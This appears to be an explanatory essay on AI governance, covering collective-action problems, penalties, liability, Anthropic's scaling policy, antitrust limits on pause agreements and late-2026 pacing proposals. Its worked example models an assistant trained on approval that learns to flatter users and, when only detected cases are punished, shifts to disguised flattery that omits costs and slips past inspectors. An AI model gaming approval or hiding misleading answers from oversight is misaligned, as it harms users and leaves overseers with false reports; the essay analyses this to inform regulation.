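If B keeps the tactic, A earns 5 by keeping it too and 2 by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 9 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it. Either way, A earns 3 more by keeping the tactic, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore keep it and earn 5 each, although each would earn 6 if both dropped it.

This is a *collective action problem*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds the same problem among AI developers: each may think it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of technology, asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

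An expected fine of more than 3 for using the tactic would lead both companies to drop it, so neither would pay the fine.

Reputation can have the same effect. Suppose users learn which app plays on their guilt, and 4 million of profit moves from a company that keeps the tactic to a rival that has dropped it. If only one company drops the tactic, it earns 6 million instead of 2 million, and its rival earns 5 million instead of 9 million. Each company therefore earns more by dropping the tactic, whatever the other does.

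Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

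The evidence here is one executive's account of his own company. Also, reputation can reward only the good behaviour that somebody sees, and engineers choosing between AI laboratories know far more about them than most people know about a companion app.

### A penalty in the café example

After ten rounds of training on approval, the café assistant flattered people 58% of the time. Suppose flattering replies can incur a penalty, and the developer subtracts the expected penalty (its size times the chance of incurring it) from their score. If a penalty of 0.5 falls on half of all flattering replies, the expected penalty is 0.25, and the score for flattery drops from 0.80 to 0.55.

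| | At the start | Ten rounds, no penalty | Ten rounds, penalty of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.0% | 19.7% | 45.8% |
| Softened | 30.0% | 21.9% | 51.0% |
| Flattering | 10.0% | 58.3% | 3.2% |
| Average worth to the user | 0.620 | 0.386 | 0.633 |

Softened replies score higher than flattery only if the expected penalty for flattery exceeds 0.15. An expected penalty of 0.10 would leave flattery with a score of 0.70, still the highest of the three, so training would take longer but end in the same place.

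Even the larger penalty doesn't make the assistant frank. It drives out the worst style, but training still selects between the other two by approval. Softened replies now score best, so they displace plain ones, which are worth more to the user. If training continues, average worth falls to 0.625 after twenty rounds and 0.615 after thirty, which is lower than at the start.

### When only detected cases are punished

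The calculation assumed that every flattering reply runs the same risk of a penalty. Suppose one flattering reply in ten is disguised: it picks out true facts that make the plan look good and leaves out the rent, rather than calling the plan brilliant. Users like it as much as open flattery, and it does them as little good, but an inspector catches it only one time in twenty. Its expected penalty is 0.025, so its score is 0.775.

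| Rounds completed | Open flattery | Disguised flattery | Replies penalised | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.620 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 0.595 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 44.3% | 2.4% | 0.437 |

A regulator who counted penalties would think that the problem had nearly halved. Flattery has in fact more than quadrupled.

The regulator could raise the penalty for cases that are hard to catch. The penalty for each detected case would have to be 3, six times the original, to bring disguised flattery down to the level of softened replies. That is harsh on a developer whose assistant left out the rent by mistake. The regulator could also examine the training. If it can see that the training rewards approval and doesn't penalize omitting the rent, it doesn't have to catch the replies one at a time.

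### Liability

Under liability law, a company pays for harm after it happens, so nobody has to write a rule for each harmful practice in advance. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei argues that AI companies should be held responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield them. But he doesn't think liability is enough on its own.

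Some harms are too small or too hard to trace for anyone to sue. The café owner who rents the more expensive card reader loses £120 a year and may never learn about the commission. If her café fails and she sues, she would have to show that better advice would have saved it.

Other harms are too large for a company to pay for. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would do £500 billion of damage, the expected damage is £5 billion. But a company with £50 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only £0.5 billion, and it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth to everyone. Developers say they fear damage on a similar scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars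 of damage.

### How a voluntary policy became law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level would require. According to Anthropic (2026), the company hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would later draw on it.

Both things happened to some degree. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. As a result, according to Anthropic, developers of the most advanced models must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

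This is better evidence for a race to the top than the stories about recruits, because outsiders can check it. But the duty that spread was to publish a plan, which costs a company much less than giving up a profitable product. These duties also concern catastrophes, so a developer can fulfil them even if its assistant flatters users.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The original policy also made a promise that would be much more expensive to keep, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that promise.

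Anthropic's reasons closely match the payoff table. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also found the capability levels much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high.

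Anthropic also argues that falling behind would be bad for safety, because it would lose its ability to do safety research and less responsible developers would take the lead. This may be true, but any company that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, and several probably do.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy rewarded concealment. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The company says it applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases.

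The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause. They still think something was lost, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and keeping it would have convincingly signaled danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release won't cause the same alarm.

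In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It kept its existing safeguards and committed to making a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective ones if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without publishing similar reports.

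### Why an agreement may be illegal

If any company that stops using a harmful tactic alone would fall behind its competitors, they could all agree to stop together. The payoff table also fits a price-fixing cartel, in which two companies earn more by both charging high prices than by competing, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The table leaves out the public, which gains when companies jointly drop a harmful tactic and loses when they jointly raise prices.

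Such agreements may violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering its justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop making and releasing products. Felstead doubts that courts would accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Act.

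The legal risk rises with the strength of the agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the other developers then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but any of them can carry on. If they sign a contract with inspections and consequences for cheating, the pause might hold, but those terms would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A scheme in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor falls between the two.

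A statute that required the pause would remove most of this difficulty, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

### The September proposals and the White House accord

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed at once to giving evaluators this access, but the other proposals depended on other developers and governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace by that evening.

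Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They will have to show that executives who praised one another's caution in public had made an agreement. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the work could begin without one.

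On 29 September, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies, although he has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he described the approach as "self-policing". Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work.

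Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it. The accord names dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. An assistant that exploited lonely users could pass every layer of control.

It is too early to judge the results. The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to hold their reviews by that date too.

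### A delay and a speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, in which he calls for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, although the essay doesn't specify those levels.

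Anthropic took some of these steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone. The payoff table predicts this gap, because a company can wait longer without falling behind if its rivals must wait too.

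OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

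The measures differ greatly in legal force. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Statutes | Require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks |
| The engineers' case | Supreme Court ruling | Rejected safety as a defence of a ban on competitive bidding |
| The subscribers' antitrust suit | Pending claim | None unless the plaintiffs win or the companies settle |
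| The White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Six companies promise controls, audits and board oversight |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | One company's decision | Anthropic can end either when it chooses |
| Amodei's principles and the Casar–Sanders bill | Proposals | None unless Congress acts |

Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, so the delay might have shown whether investors punish restraint. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day and that the company's October filing for the share sale had disclosed a delay of more than a month. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. In the filing, Anthropic had also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to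 competitors and cost it revenue.

### What slowing down costs

The subscribers who sued Anthropic and its rivals want the better models they are paying for. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and if he is right, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. He replies that the value of a delay depends on what developers do with it. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but that developers can learn a lot from current models.

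That is a reasonable answer for research, though it depends on companies spending the extra time as he hopes. How much useful technology a rule prevents also depends on what the rule targets. A penalty on flattery leaves a developer free to improve its assistant in every other way, while a general limit on progress slows cancer research along with cyberattacks. Blocking particular models that lack matching safeguards, as Amodei prefers, at least prevents less useful technology than capping everybody's computing power.

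### Who benefits from the rules

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Fixed costs support this argument. If audits and reports cost £20 million a year, a company with £20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with £50 million would spend 40%. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which spares small ones until they catch up. But a rising company would still face a sudden large expense just as it begins to threaten the leaders, which gives it a reason to stay slightly below the threshold.

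Slowing all the leaders equally would also tend to keep them in their present order. Amodei's first essay counts it as a benefit that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a critic would object to the slowdown for that very reason. Still, a rule can benefit both the company that proposes it and the public, as a rule against fake reviews would if an honest hotel proposed it.

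The article raises a similar doubt about evaluators. It reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years for evaluation work. An evaluator with that much to lose has a conflict of interest similar to that of the adviser who depends on commissions, even if all its reports are accurate.

### Promises and paperwork

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches notes that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, although a false statement in the share filing would have been legally risky. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies, so a team that wants to use a new model early has a reason to describe its project as safety research. Amodei calls his company's voluntary steps experiments and says that only a law can secure wide compliance.

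Goodhart's law also applies to the measures that a law sets. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one that is "for real". A legal filing and an internal policy can have different purposes, so having both doesn't prove bad faith. But a regulator who reads only the legal filing will mostly learn how well the company writes such documents, not how it manages risk.

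Evaluators inside the company are the most promising answer to this, because they could see which behaviour the training rewards before anyone wrote a report about it. In Amodei's plan, they would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents themselves. thezvi finds that companies have so far let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.
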